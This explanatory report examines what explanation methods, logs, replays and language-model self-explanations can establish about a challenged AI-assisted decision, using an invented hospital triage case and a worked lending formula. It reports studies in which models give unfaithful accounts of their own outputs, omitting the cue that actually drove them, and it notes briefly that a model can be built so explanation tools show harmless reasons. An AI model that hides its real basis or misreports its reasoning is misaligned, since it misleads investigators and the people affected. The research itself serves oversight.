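# Explainability, monitoring and oversight of AI: what they can establish about a past decision

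## What has to be established when an AI-assisted decision is challenged?

Hospitals, banks, employers and public authorities use machine-learning models to help decide whom to treat first, whom to lend to, whom to interview and who qualifies for a benefit. Sometimes the software makes the decision itself, and sometimes it produces a score, label or text that a person considers when deciding. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) counts both as automated decision-making because an automated process helps produce the outcome in each case.

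People who object to an AI-assisted decision can take it to a complaints office, a regulator or a court. In England and Wales, a coroner may also investigate how a person died. Whoever hears the challenge has to find out what happened and then decide who answers for it. Even finding out what happened can fail at the first step. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how a system had calculated rental subsidies because the system was a third party's protected intellectual property.

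### Accountability, explanation and blame

Much of the research on AI takes its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the European Union. Bovens wanted a way to tell whether European institutions were accountable, but the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", so he first defined it narrowly. In his definition, an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

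Bovens concludes that reporting and debate are not enough without that last condition, because an actor who risks nothing is only volunteering information. The forum need not impose a penalty, or even have the power to do so. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Transparency alone is not enough either, because a hospital could publish everything it knows about a model without any particular body reading it and asking questions.

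Explanation is one part of accountability. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) follows earlier work in distinguishing it from justification: an explanation describes how someone reached a decision, while a justification gives reasons that make the decision acceptable. A hospital could explain how a patient's risk score came about and still have no good reason for letting a patient with that score wait. Research on AI often uses "explanation" more narrowly, to mean an account of how a model reached its output. Cobbe and colleagues object that problems with a decision often start outside the model, in the purpose it serves or in the assumptions of the people who designed and used it.

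Blame is also a separate matter. Bovens points out that forums often judge conduct favourably, and some investigators do not assign fault at all. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients without finding blame or liability. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, coroners must report circumstances that create a risk of future deaths to whoever may be able to act on them, and the recipient must reply in writing within 56 days.

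A recent case from Hull illustrates how such a challenge works, although nothing in the published accounts suggests that AI played a part. Garth Pretorius, 36, died in January 2025 after treatment for sepsis came 24 hours late. The delay followed his "effectively being sent home" from Hull Royal Infirmary, in the coroner's words, and the coroner concluded that it had more than minimally contributed to his death, according to Pye (2026), in *Coroner investigating death criticises ED for using two triage systems*. The coroner's report, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published as *Garth Pretorius* (2026), raised the organisational problem that some staff sorted patients by the Manchester Triage System and others by a different method. The hospital had to state what it would do about this problem and by when, or explain why it would do nothing.

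Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that AI laboratories, and the hospitals and banks that use their systems, should record a named person for every consequential decision. They warn that a record "provides answerability, not accountability, on its own". Accountability also requires a body that can order a correction, a remedy or a sanction based on that record.

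An AI system cannot be the party that answers for a decision. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of 7 July 2026 on English private law starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so the law must allocate responsibility among people and organisations. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Bovens's definition of accountability, since nobody can sue or punish an AI system, and it cannot stand before a forum and answer. The paper also argues that some arrangements leave no one who can. Its example is an autonomous software agent that attacked a volunteer programmer while posing as a human, and whose operator nobody could identify.

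Hospitals tend to have the opposite difficulty, because too many identifiable people and organisations could be held responsible. HSSIB's interim chief executive wrote in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that managing the safety of AI "is not the responsibility of any one organisation". That is sensible policy, but it complicates an inquiry. Bovens calls this difficulty the problem of many hands and describes four ways to deal with it. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, start with the person at the top, hold any member responsible for the conduct of all, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. The choice determines how much the forum must find out. A forum proceeding against the hospital as a whole can largely skip the question of which employee did what, but one proceeding against a single nurse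 needs to know what that nurse had in view and did about it.

### The chain from input to effect

In an invented case, a patient comes to a hospital's emergency department, and a nurse enters the patient's details into a computer. A triage model, which estimates how urgently each patient needs care, computes a risk of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other software converts the number to "amber", and the nurse's screen shows "amber, review within four hours". The nurse sends the patient home, and the patient suffers serious harm.

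The provider is the company that supplied the system, and the deployer is the hospital that uses it to make decisions. The model output is 0.62, the value the model computed before any other software changed it. The shown output is the words on the nurse's screen. Post-processing is everything that turns the model output into the shown output, including thresholds, rounding, filtering and layout. The evidence for each link tends to be held in a different place.

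| Link | In the invented case | Who usually holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Symptoms, measurements and history that reach the model | The hospital, in the patient's record; outside suppliers, for any data they feed in |
| Model output | 0.62 | The provider, if the model runs on its servers; otherwise the hospital |
| Post-processing | 0.62 becomes "amber" | Whoever set the thresholds: the provider, an integrator or the hospital's own IT staff |
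| Shown output | "Amber, review within four hours" | The hospital, or the supplier of the software that draws the screen |
| Human decision | The nurse sends the patient home | The hospital, in its notes, and the nurse, from memory |
| Effect | The patient comes to harm | The patient, the family and whoever treats the patient next |

The hospital will have to do most of the explaining, but it may control only half of these links. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes this as a gap between legal duty and technical visibility. A company that connects its systems to an outside AI service often logs the inputs and outputs but not the model version, configuration, thresholds or post-processing behind a particular result. Suppliers also update and replace the models they host, so a system that a hospital tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

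Knowledge of how a result was produced is also split among companies further up the supply chain than the provider. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see who else contributed to a result. That point may be only one or two steps away. In products built on language models, every company in the chain can add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives along with the user's text. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each company can see only the prompts it wrote. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes the same split in recruitment, among data vendors, model developers, platforms and employers.

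Some of the evidence does not exist. One cause is what Cobbe, Lee and Singh call "unwitting opacity", where the people who build and run a system do not think to record how the organisation around it works. Brandes makes a related complaint about decisions in general, which is that organisations usually keep the inputs and the outcome but less often the step between, such as which rule someone applied and with what limits. Later readers then take the outcome to mean more than it did. For example, "amber" might have meant only that the patient could safely wait in the department for four hours, but a later reader could take it to mean that the patient could go home.

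Brandes's own evidence is limited and comes from another field: 25 statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. Eighteen of them included no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. A language model coded the statements, and Brandes checked the coding. The general observation is still plausible, because the step between input and outcome is the one that no single department is responsible for.

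### The factual questions

Hill Dickinson's *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists what a coroner may want to know about AI-assisted triage: who designed, trained or validated the algorithm, which clinicians relied on it, and whether the "decision" belongs to the clinician, the hospital or the developer. Nobody can sensibly answer the last question without first establishing some simpler facts, of which there are six in the invented case.

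1. What went in? The data that reached the model need not match what the patient told the nurse. If someone typed a temperature of 37.9 for 39.7, the model may have worked as designed on the wrong facts.

2. What did the model compute? An inquiry would want to confirm the 0.62 and to know which version of the model produced it.

3. Why did the model compute that? The inquiry is asking which inputs pushed the score up or down, and whether a sound model would have scored this patient higher.

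4. What did the nurse see, and when? The nurse may never have seen the number. The label may have appeared, or changed, after the patient had left.

5. What did the nurse do? The nurse may have examined the patient again, asked a doctor, or followed the label without a second look. The nurse's own account will date from after the harm, and Brandes warns that a reader cannot tell a late record from a rationalisation, even where it is accurate.

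6. What did the hospital already know about the model's errors? If earlier patients with similar symptoms had also scored too low, and someone had noticed, attention moves from the nurse to the people who left the model running.

That last question is complicated because a hospital may honestly have known nothing. Suppliers may withhold what they know about risks, most likely for commercial reasons, or may not realise they have created one, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). Reports from the wards may not arrive either. When HSSIB opened an investigation in 2026 into software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, it found signs that routes for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents were not yet mature, as HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) records. If the hospital knew nothing, an inquiry would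 have to ask what it ought to have known, which depends on a standard as well as on facts.

The question "why" can also be about either the system or the people using it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework now under revision, matches three properties of a system to three questions: transparency to what happened, explainability to how the system made a decision, and interpretability to why. All three concern the system. The patient's family will probably care more about why the nurse sent the patient home and why the hospital thought an amber patient could wait four hours, and an account of the model's arithmetic doesn't explain either.

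### The tools and the questions they address

Several tools are meant to explain why the model computed what it did. An explanation method is a procedure, separate from the model, that estimates which inputs mattered to an output. For the 0.62, it might rank the patient's age and pulse highest. If the system is a language model, there are two further sources. A self-explanation is the text the model produces when asked afterwards why it gave an output. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text it writes before its answer.

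Monitoring and model review are both relevant to what the hospital already knew. Monitoring continuously measures a deployed model's inputs, outputs and errors across many cases. NIST describes its purpose as confirming that a system is performing as intended. Model review covers an organisation's checks on a model as a whole, such as validation, approval and audit. Validation needs objective evidence that the model meets the requirements of a specific use, which here would be sorting emergency patients in this hospital.

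Human oversight means that a person reviews individual outputs and has the power to reject them. It exists mainly to stop a bad output before it does harm. After the event, it is relevant to what the nurse did and whether the nurse could have acted differently.

A log is a time-stamped record that a system writes automatically while it runs. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records from a system, which capture how it ran, from records about a system, which describe how an organisation commissioned, built and monitored it. Logs are records from the system, and they can show its inputs, what the model computed, what the nurse saw and which buttons the nurse pressed. They include the nurse's reasons only if somebody types them in.

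With the logged inputs and settings, an investigator can also attempt a replay, running the same model again to reproduce or test a past output. In the invented case, the investigator could use a replay to check whether the model gave 0.62, or to find the score it would have given if someone had typed the right temperature.

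## Can an explanation method show why a model gave a past output?

Suppose the inquiry into the invented triage case has confirmed that the model computed 0.62 and now wants to know why it computed that number and not a higher one. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that although engineers can look at every calculation inside a neural network, there are too many to survey, and a single one means little on its own.

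In the best-known explanation methods (LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations), an analyst runs the model on altered inputs and infers from the outputs which inputs seem to have mattered, without examining the model's internal workings. Researchers call these methods post hoc because they start from an output that already exists. A language model can also write an account of its own output, but that is a different kind of evidence.

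### Models that people can read

Some models are simple enough to need no explanation method. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of a model that predicts the risk of diabetes from age, weight and body mass index. If a model is a short formula or a small decision tree, an investigator can reproduce a past output by hand from the recorded inputs, and that calculation explains the output.

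A hypothetical lender uses a very simple model that scores applicants by multiplying debt by utilisation. Debt is what an applicant owes on loans, and utilisation is how heavily the applicant uses credit cards, both on simplified scales. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 3, so it refuses an applicant with debt 2 and utilisation 3, whose score is 6.

Babic and colleagues favour readable models where developers can build them, but say this is difficult with images, text and large health records. A simple model that performs as well as the complex one may be hard to find or may not exist. However, Buijsman notes that empirical studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so a bank or hospital working with a modest table of measurements has good reason to try a readable model first.

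Language models are a harder case because, as Leonelli (2026) points out in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, nobody can replace one with a decision tree. The paper proposes putting a readable probability model between the language model and the decision. Either way, an organisation has to install the readable model before it makes the decision that someone later challenges. A hospital that installs one after a patient is harmed can explain the new model's scores, but it still can't explain why the old model gave 0.62.

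### LIME: a simpler model fitted around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one output by fitting a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the complex model's behaviour near that case. The procedure has four steps.

1. Take the input to be explained, here debt 2 and utilisation 3.
2. Generate many slightly altered versions of it and run the original model on each.
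3. Give the versions closest to the original the most weight.
4. Fit a straight-line formula to the results and report its coefficients as the importance of each input.

Near this applicant, the best straight-line formula is 3 × debt + 2 × utilisation − 6, which gives the right score of 6. A small rise in debt adds more to the score than an equal rise in utilisation, so LIME would list debt first.

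The same formula fails for other people. An applicant with debt 4 and utilisation 1 actually scores 4, but the formula gives 8. Babic and colleagues explain that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. This is harmless if everyone remembers that the coefficients describe one small neighbourhood. However, the analyst also has to choose the neighbourhood's size, and a different size can produce different coefficients.

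### SHAP: dividing the output among the inputs

SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's gain fairly among its members. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a shared taxi that costs 20 dollars. If Alice calls it first, her ride costs 10 dollars and adding Bob raises the fare by 10. If Bob calls it first, his ride costs 15 dollars and adding Alice raises the fare by 5. Each person's share is the average over the two orders, which is 7.50 dollars for Alice and 12.50 for Bob.

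In SHAP the inputs take the place of the passengers and the model's output takes the place of the fare. The difficulty is that a model usually cannot run with an input missing. The analyst therefore fills each gap from a baseline, which is a reference case or a sample of background cases. Write v(S) for the model's output when the inputs in the set S keep their real values and all the others come from the baseline. If there are several background cases, v(S) is the average. The Shapley value of input i, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, set it out, is

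φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the output when input i joins the others. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each order simply counts for half.

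Under the lender's formula, a first baseline of debt 1 and utilisation 0 gives a score of 1 × 0 = 0.

- If debt changes to its real value first, the score is 2 × 0 = 0, so debt adds nothing. Utilisation then takes the score to 6 and adds 6.
- If utilisation changes first, the score is 1 × 3 = 3, so utilisation adds 3. Debt then adds the other 3.

The average for debt is (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5, and for utilisation (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5. A baseline of debt 0 and utilisation 2 also scores 0 but gives very different shares.

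| Baseline (debt, utilisation) | Score with only debt changed | Score with only utilisation changed | Score with both changed | Shapley value of debt | Shapley value of utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (0, 2) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 × 3 = 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Both pairs of values add up to 6. The model, the applicant and the score are the same, and nobody has made a mistake, yet the main reason has switched from utilisation to debt. Knowing more about the model would not help, because the whole formula is already known. The score is a product, like the area of a rectangle, so how much of it comes from debt can be determined only after someone has chosen a comparison.

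A refusal letter that gave utilisation as the main reason would therefore leave out the qualification "compared with someone who has debt 1 and utilisation 0". Analysts usually use many background cases, which makes the choice of comparison less obvious, but they still have to choose the cases. A lender could compare the applicant with everyone who applied or only with those it accepted.

An analyst must also choose how to fill the gaps. Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish two approaches in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide an output among inputs. The first fills the gaps with baseline values regardless of the other inputs, while the second uses only values that go with the known ones. The two agree only if the inputs are independent of each other. With the first, an analyst might run a triage model on a four-year-old with the medical history of an eighty-year-old.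 The second avoids such patients but requires estimates of which values occur together. Sarpong and Commey conclude that all methods of this kind rely on assumptions, which they want researchers to report with the results.

### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation has the form "had X been different, the result would have changed". An algorithm usually produces one by searching for an altered input that changes the result while staying as similar as possible to the original (Huang and Grote, 2026, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*).

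The refused applicant would have got the loan with either debt of 1 or utilisation of 1.5. The change in debt is smaller on the raw scales, but each change is a reduction by half, so whether one counts as smaller depends on how the lender measures similarity. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) starts from the problem that one decision can have several valid counterfactuals. A lender facing a complaint could truthfully give the one that sounds least objectionable.

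Counterfactuals also answer a narrower question than "why". *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes that question as what would need to change for the decision to be different. The answer helps an applicant who plans to apply again. Huang and Grote distinguish this use from contesting a past decision, which requires grounds for revoking it. They are pessimistic about using counterfactuals to contest decisions, and in particular find them an inefficient way to detect errors in the data or the computation.

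In the triage case, for example, someone entered the patient's temperature as 37.9 instead of 39.7. A search for the closest counterfactual might find that the label would have been red if the patient had been 15 years older, which may be true but has nothing to do with the mistake. Even a counterfactual about temperature would help only someone who knew the real reading. Comparing the model's input with the patient's notes would reveal the error faster.

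Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people test their own counterfactuals a limited number of times, which would suit an inquiry well.

### How often explanations disagree

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen this happen. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. They also compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found frequent disagreement across types of model and data. When they showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

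The lender's example would lead one to expect some of this disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) draws on earlier work that traces disagreement to how methods treat inputs that act in combination and how they treat correlated inputs. A single method can also produce conflicting explanations. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, notes that the choice of baseline can strongly affect the result.

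Even with the method and settings fixed, SHAP can give different results between runs. Calculating exact Shapley values usually takes too long, so most versions of SHAP estimate them from random samples. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on each case, keeping the trained model and the input the same but drawing a new sample of 100 background cases each time. They chose 100 because SHAP's official tutorials commonly use it.

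With a neural network and a large dataset of borrowers, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A better sampling technique reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, one about credit and one about diabetes, the same input ranked first in about 96 to 97% of runs. The instability is therefore serious in some settings and minor in others, and an explanation can be unstable even when the model's prediction is confident. An investigator can check how stable an explanation is by running the method several times.

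A repeatable explanation can still be incorrect. Hwang and colleagues also tested a version of SHAP that replaces the background cases with a compressed summary. Its runs agreed with each other much better, but on the borrower dataset, the top three features in between 78 and 90% of its explanations differed from the full-background result by more than the researchers' threshold. Using the summary consistently changed, by a small amount, what the explanations measured.

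Explanations can also differ between models that make the same prediction. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and one linear model on each of 24 datasets, then applied SHAP to the cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between two models, the rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical order. In a US dataset on reoffending, for defendants rated high-risk by two of the models, the main factor was prior convictions in one model and age in the other.

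The models agreed on the predicted category, but their underlying scores may have differed. The gap between tree-based and linear models was also much smaller with LIME (0.078) than with SHAP (0.261). Random sampling explains little of the disagreement among the tree-based models, because the study used an exact version of SHAP for them, and ten runs on the same input gave identical values.

An inquiry cannot rely on a substitute model to explain a past output. If the hospital's supplier has since replaced the triage model, an explanation method may give a different explanation for the new model than for the old one, even if both rate the patient amber.

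Someone who wants to hide the real basis of a model's outputs can also build the model so that these tools report harmless reasons.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that better software cannot fix all of the disagreements described so far. Feature attribution means giving each input a number for its contribution, as SHAP does. Their results cover every attribution method with two properties.

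- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

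Now take two possible ways in which the model might behave near a given case. For instance, the risk score might rise as the patient's pulse rises, or it might fall. An investigator looks at the attribution for pulse and decides between them. Call the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour the specificity, and the probability of correctly detecting the second the sensitivity. The main theorem is that, in the worst case over the models under consideration,

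specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on each, which already reaches this limit. The attribution therefore cannot guarantee a better result than guessing.

If pulse is the model's only input, completeness requires its attribution to equal the patient's score minus the baseline score. On a graph of score against pulse, this is the difference in height between two points on the model's curve. Two models whose curves pass through both points therefore receive the same attribution, even if one curve is rising at the patient's pulse and the other is falling. Conversely, two models that behave identically near the patient's pulse can receive different attributions because they differ far away, near the baseline.

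The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary within a neighbourhood of the case, and the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to match any of the behaviours in question near the case and still vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. The theorem does not cover LIME. Nor does it cover measuring the model's slope at the patient's values, which is reliable for very small changes.

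The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular SHAP result is wrong. The methods might work better on real models than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight standard datasets, training ten neural networks on each and testing 20 cases per network. One task was to predict from the attribution whether raising an input would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing. LIME and the slope-based methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images no method did much better than chance.

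It is therefore unsafe to assume, as readers of SHAP charts commonly do, that a positive value means more of the input would raise the score, or that a value of zero means the input made no difference. The lender's formula shows the second error. With a baseline of debt 2 and utilisation 0, SHAP assigns 0 to debt and the whole 6 to utilisation, although halving the applicant's debt would halve the score.

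### What a test on the preserved model can establish

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then running it many times with the relevant inputs changed. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues had proposed something similar years earlier in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017). They suggested that a court wanting to know whether race had affected a loan decision could have the system run again with only the race changed. If the result changes, race made a difference to that system's treatment of that application. This test doesn't require anyone to inspect the system's internals or disclose a trade secret.

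In the triage case, the investigator would start by replaying the original input. If the replay doesn't return 0.62, the model, the input or some setting differs from the original, and any explanation would describe a different computation. If it does, the investigator can rerun the model with the correct temperature. If the score then rises to 0.81 and the label turns red, the investigator learns that the correct temperature would have changed the label, which is more useful than a chart showing that temperature contributed 0.07 to the score.

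An explanation of the 0.62 covers only the model's output, but the nurse saw "amber", which post-processing produced from that score. An input could account for much of the score even if no realistic change to it would have moved the score across the threshold. The investigator should therefore run the altered inputs through the post-processing as well.

The tests can also mislead someone who changes only one thing at a time. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has either a recent bankruptcy or no income. For an applicant with both, removing either one leaves the refusal in place, which could wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Removing a sensitive input can also be uninformative because a system can reconstruct characteristics such as age or gender from shopping patterns or health records, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn. Some altered inputs also describe a person who could not exist.

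Even a sound test describes only the model. If the score falls when the investigator removes a diagnosis of asthma, the model treats asthma as a sign of risk. The test doesn't show whether asthma made this patient's condition more dangerous, which is a medical question, or what the nurse would have done with a red label.

All of this requires the exact model and the exact input. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that an AI system does not automatically store information about its decisions, so its designers have to plan for storage. A doctor can at least try to remember a diagnosis, but no explanation method can recover the 0.62 if the hospital has kept neither the inputs nor the model.

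### Explanation or justification?

Babic and colleagues think searching for a model's reasons is misguided. They draw on a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood so that the transfusion service will test him for it. Getting tested is his motivating reason. It explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he put other people at risk when his own doctor could have tested him.

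Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc methods cannot supply the motivating reasons they are meant to provide. LIME fits a second model to an existing output and gives that model's coefficients as the reasons for the first model's output, which Babic and colleagues call a rationalisation. They extend the criticism to SHAP. They also argue that the methods do not supply normative reasons, because a technical procedure for approximating a model does not reliably track moral considerations.

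They then ask what a patient called Tom should be told if an algorithm has put him low in the queue for a kidney. Their answer includes how much he needs it, how likely a transplant is to succeed, how he compares with the other patients, and perhaps an assurance that race played no part. They compare this to an appeal, where the judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without trying to discover the trial judge's actual motives. They also argue that trust does not require an explanation, because doctors and patients trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works. They conclude that people affected by automated decisions need a right to justification, whatever the law may say about explanations.

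The criticism is convincing against the coefficients of a surrogate model but weaker against a direct test of the model. "With a higher income you would have got the loan" is a guess if someone reads it off LIME's linear approximation, but a fact about the model if someone has run the model with the higher income. The same applies to Leonelli's objection that challenging a LIME or SHAP explanation means challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself.

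Justification also depends on facts about what the system did. To show that understanding a system can reduce trust in it, Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that marks patients down for driving a red sports car. But people can object to this rule only once they have found it, and in an opaque model the obvious way to find it is to change the car in the input and run the model again. Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that an appeal court would care about evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe, so what moved the decision-maker does matter when it was something improper.

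Another problem with the comparison to an appeal is that the trial judge wrote an opinion at the time, whereas the triage model produced only a number. The hospital would have to write its justification after the patient came to harm, when it has a strong incentive to make the decision sound reasonable. It might well be able to justify letting amber patients wait four hours, but it would still owe the family an explanation of why this patient was rated amber, because accountability as Bovens defines it requires both justification and explanation.

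Buijsman defends explanations on different grounds. He mainly argues against the view that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation, but his argument also bears on Babic and colleagues' claim that people can trust a reliable and justifiable system without one. Buijsman argues that an accurate system rarely makes decisions alone. The people who use it may follow it when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right, and good reasons for its outputs would make them easier to check.

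Explanations should also help to correct mistakes. An applicant who can see the data can point out a wrong figure, but needs to know something about the reasoning to dispute it. An organisation that knows why a system failed has a better chance of preventing the next failure. Buijsman therefore concludes that even someone who cares only about results should want explanations, because oversight and correction affect the results.

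The argument's weak point is its evidence, as Buijsman largely admits. Showing people feature rankings or counterfactuals has improved their decisions little or not at all, although a few explanations designed for a particular task did better. Buijsman blames the current methods, because people who saw these explanations became no better at predicting what the system would do. That is a reasonable interpretation, but it means the argument supports explanations that nobody can yet provide for many systems.

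The argument is also about how well decisions turn out in general. A ranking of inputs that prompted a nurse to take a second look would be useful even if it misdescribed the model, and an accurate ranking might not help anyone. Evidence that explanations improve outcomes therefore would not show that a particular explanation of the 0.62 is true.

Buijsman's practical proposal, to keep opaque systems at some distance from the final decision, may be of more use to an inquiry. A person can then explain the decision without having to explain the model. In one of the paper's examples, a sepsis system suggests which tests to run and the doctor makes the diagnosis. In another, an insurer's software pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help, so every refusal comes from a person who can give reasons for it. On the same principle, a triage system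 could prompt the nurse to retake the patient's temperature and leave the nurse to judge how long the patient can wait.

However, explaining the doctor's decision can never be completely separated from explaining the model. If the sepsis system fails to suggest the one test that would have revealed the infection, the doctor can explain the diagnosis from the available results, but explaining why that test was missing may require explaining why the model didn't suggest it.

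## Can a language model truthfully account for its own past output?

Suppose the hospital in the invented case had used a language model that read the nurse's notes and wrote "amber, review within four hours" without computing a score. An investigator could still run the model on altered notes, but could also ask it why it had chosen amber, and would get a fluent answer within seconds.

That answer would be a self-explanation, written during the inquiry. The hospital may also have saved the original reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought. Engineers can supply a third kind of evidence, which doesn't rely on the model's words, by running the model again and measuring the activity inside its network.

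Researchers call an account faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the output, and plausible if it sounds reasonable. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, stresses that a plausible account need not be faithful. An inquiry can't establish that an account is faithful by reading it more carefully, so researchers have had to devise experiments in which they already know part of the right answer.

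### Asking the model afterwards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running the text so far through its network each time. To answer "why did you choose amber?", it processes the nurse's notes, its earlier answer and the new question. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes this as a separate computation that starts from an answer already given. Information about what drove the first answer may still exist in the network, but nothing guarantees that the second computation uses it. The model could instead infer a likely reason from the notes and the word "amber", as a doctor who had never met the patient could.

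If the investigator opens a new session, the model has only the text the investigator pastes in. If the supplier has replaced the model since, the account comes from a different model.

Eftekharizadeh tested self-explanations against a known cause, using 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence attributing a particular wrong option to a domain expert. In the study's three main models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The three main models are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. But the text that the models processed again when explaining their answers included the expert's opinion, so they could have mentioned it without any insight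 into their own workings.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six frontier models on only three short texts. Students aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand, and the youngest had written the most formal answer. The models had to match the answers to the writers' ages and genders. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model what had led to its original matches.

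DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114, compared with 18 of 96 for Claude Fable 5. But when the models saw the texts without any information about their source, DeepSeek V4 matched only 23% correctly, no better than guessing, though its average stated confidence was 88%. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly with a confidence of 67%. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis does not correspond to the quality of its judgement.

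DeepSeek V4 may well have relied on stereotypes, so its self-criticism could be true, but the study had no independent measure of what drove its guesses. For an inquiry, it is more worrying that the model gave each explanation after receiving the right answer. A question about a patient who came to harm would likewise reveal to the model that "amber" was a mistake. The model might then apologise in detail for overlooking the fever, whether or not the fever had played any part.

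The wording of the surrounding text can also change what models report about themselves. Szeider asked four frontier models from 2025 to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With every action, the model had to rate its own strain from 1 to 7. It could also use a tool that was described as resetting its "internal processing state" but did nothing. Immediately after the models used this tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A neutral tool that reported the system's status had less effect. The comforting description alone was enough to produce the fall, and in two of the four models an explicit instruction to ignore such language did not prevent it.

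These were ratings of a supposed inner state, given during the task, so the result does not directly apply to reasons given months later. It is still a good reason to avoid leading questions. An investigator who asks "why did you miss the sepsis?" may get a different account from one who asks "why amber?".

Language models often vary from run to run, so the same question can produce different accounts. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. An investigator should ask several times and keep all the answers.

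### Evidence that self-explanations contain some information

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer to predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short descriptions, such as that of a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in no more than two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure of success was

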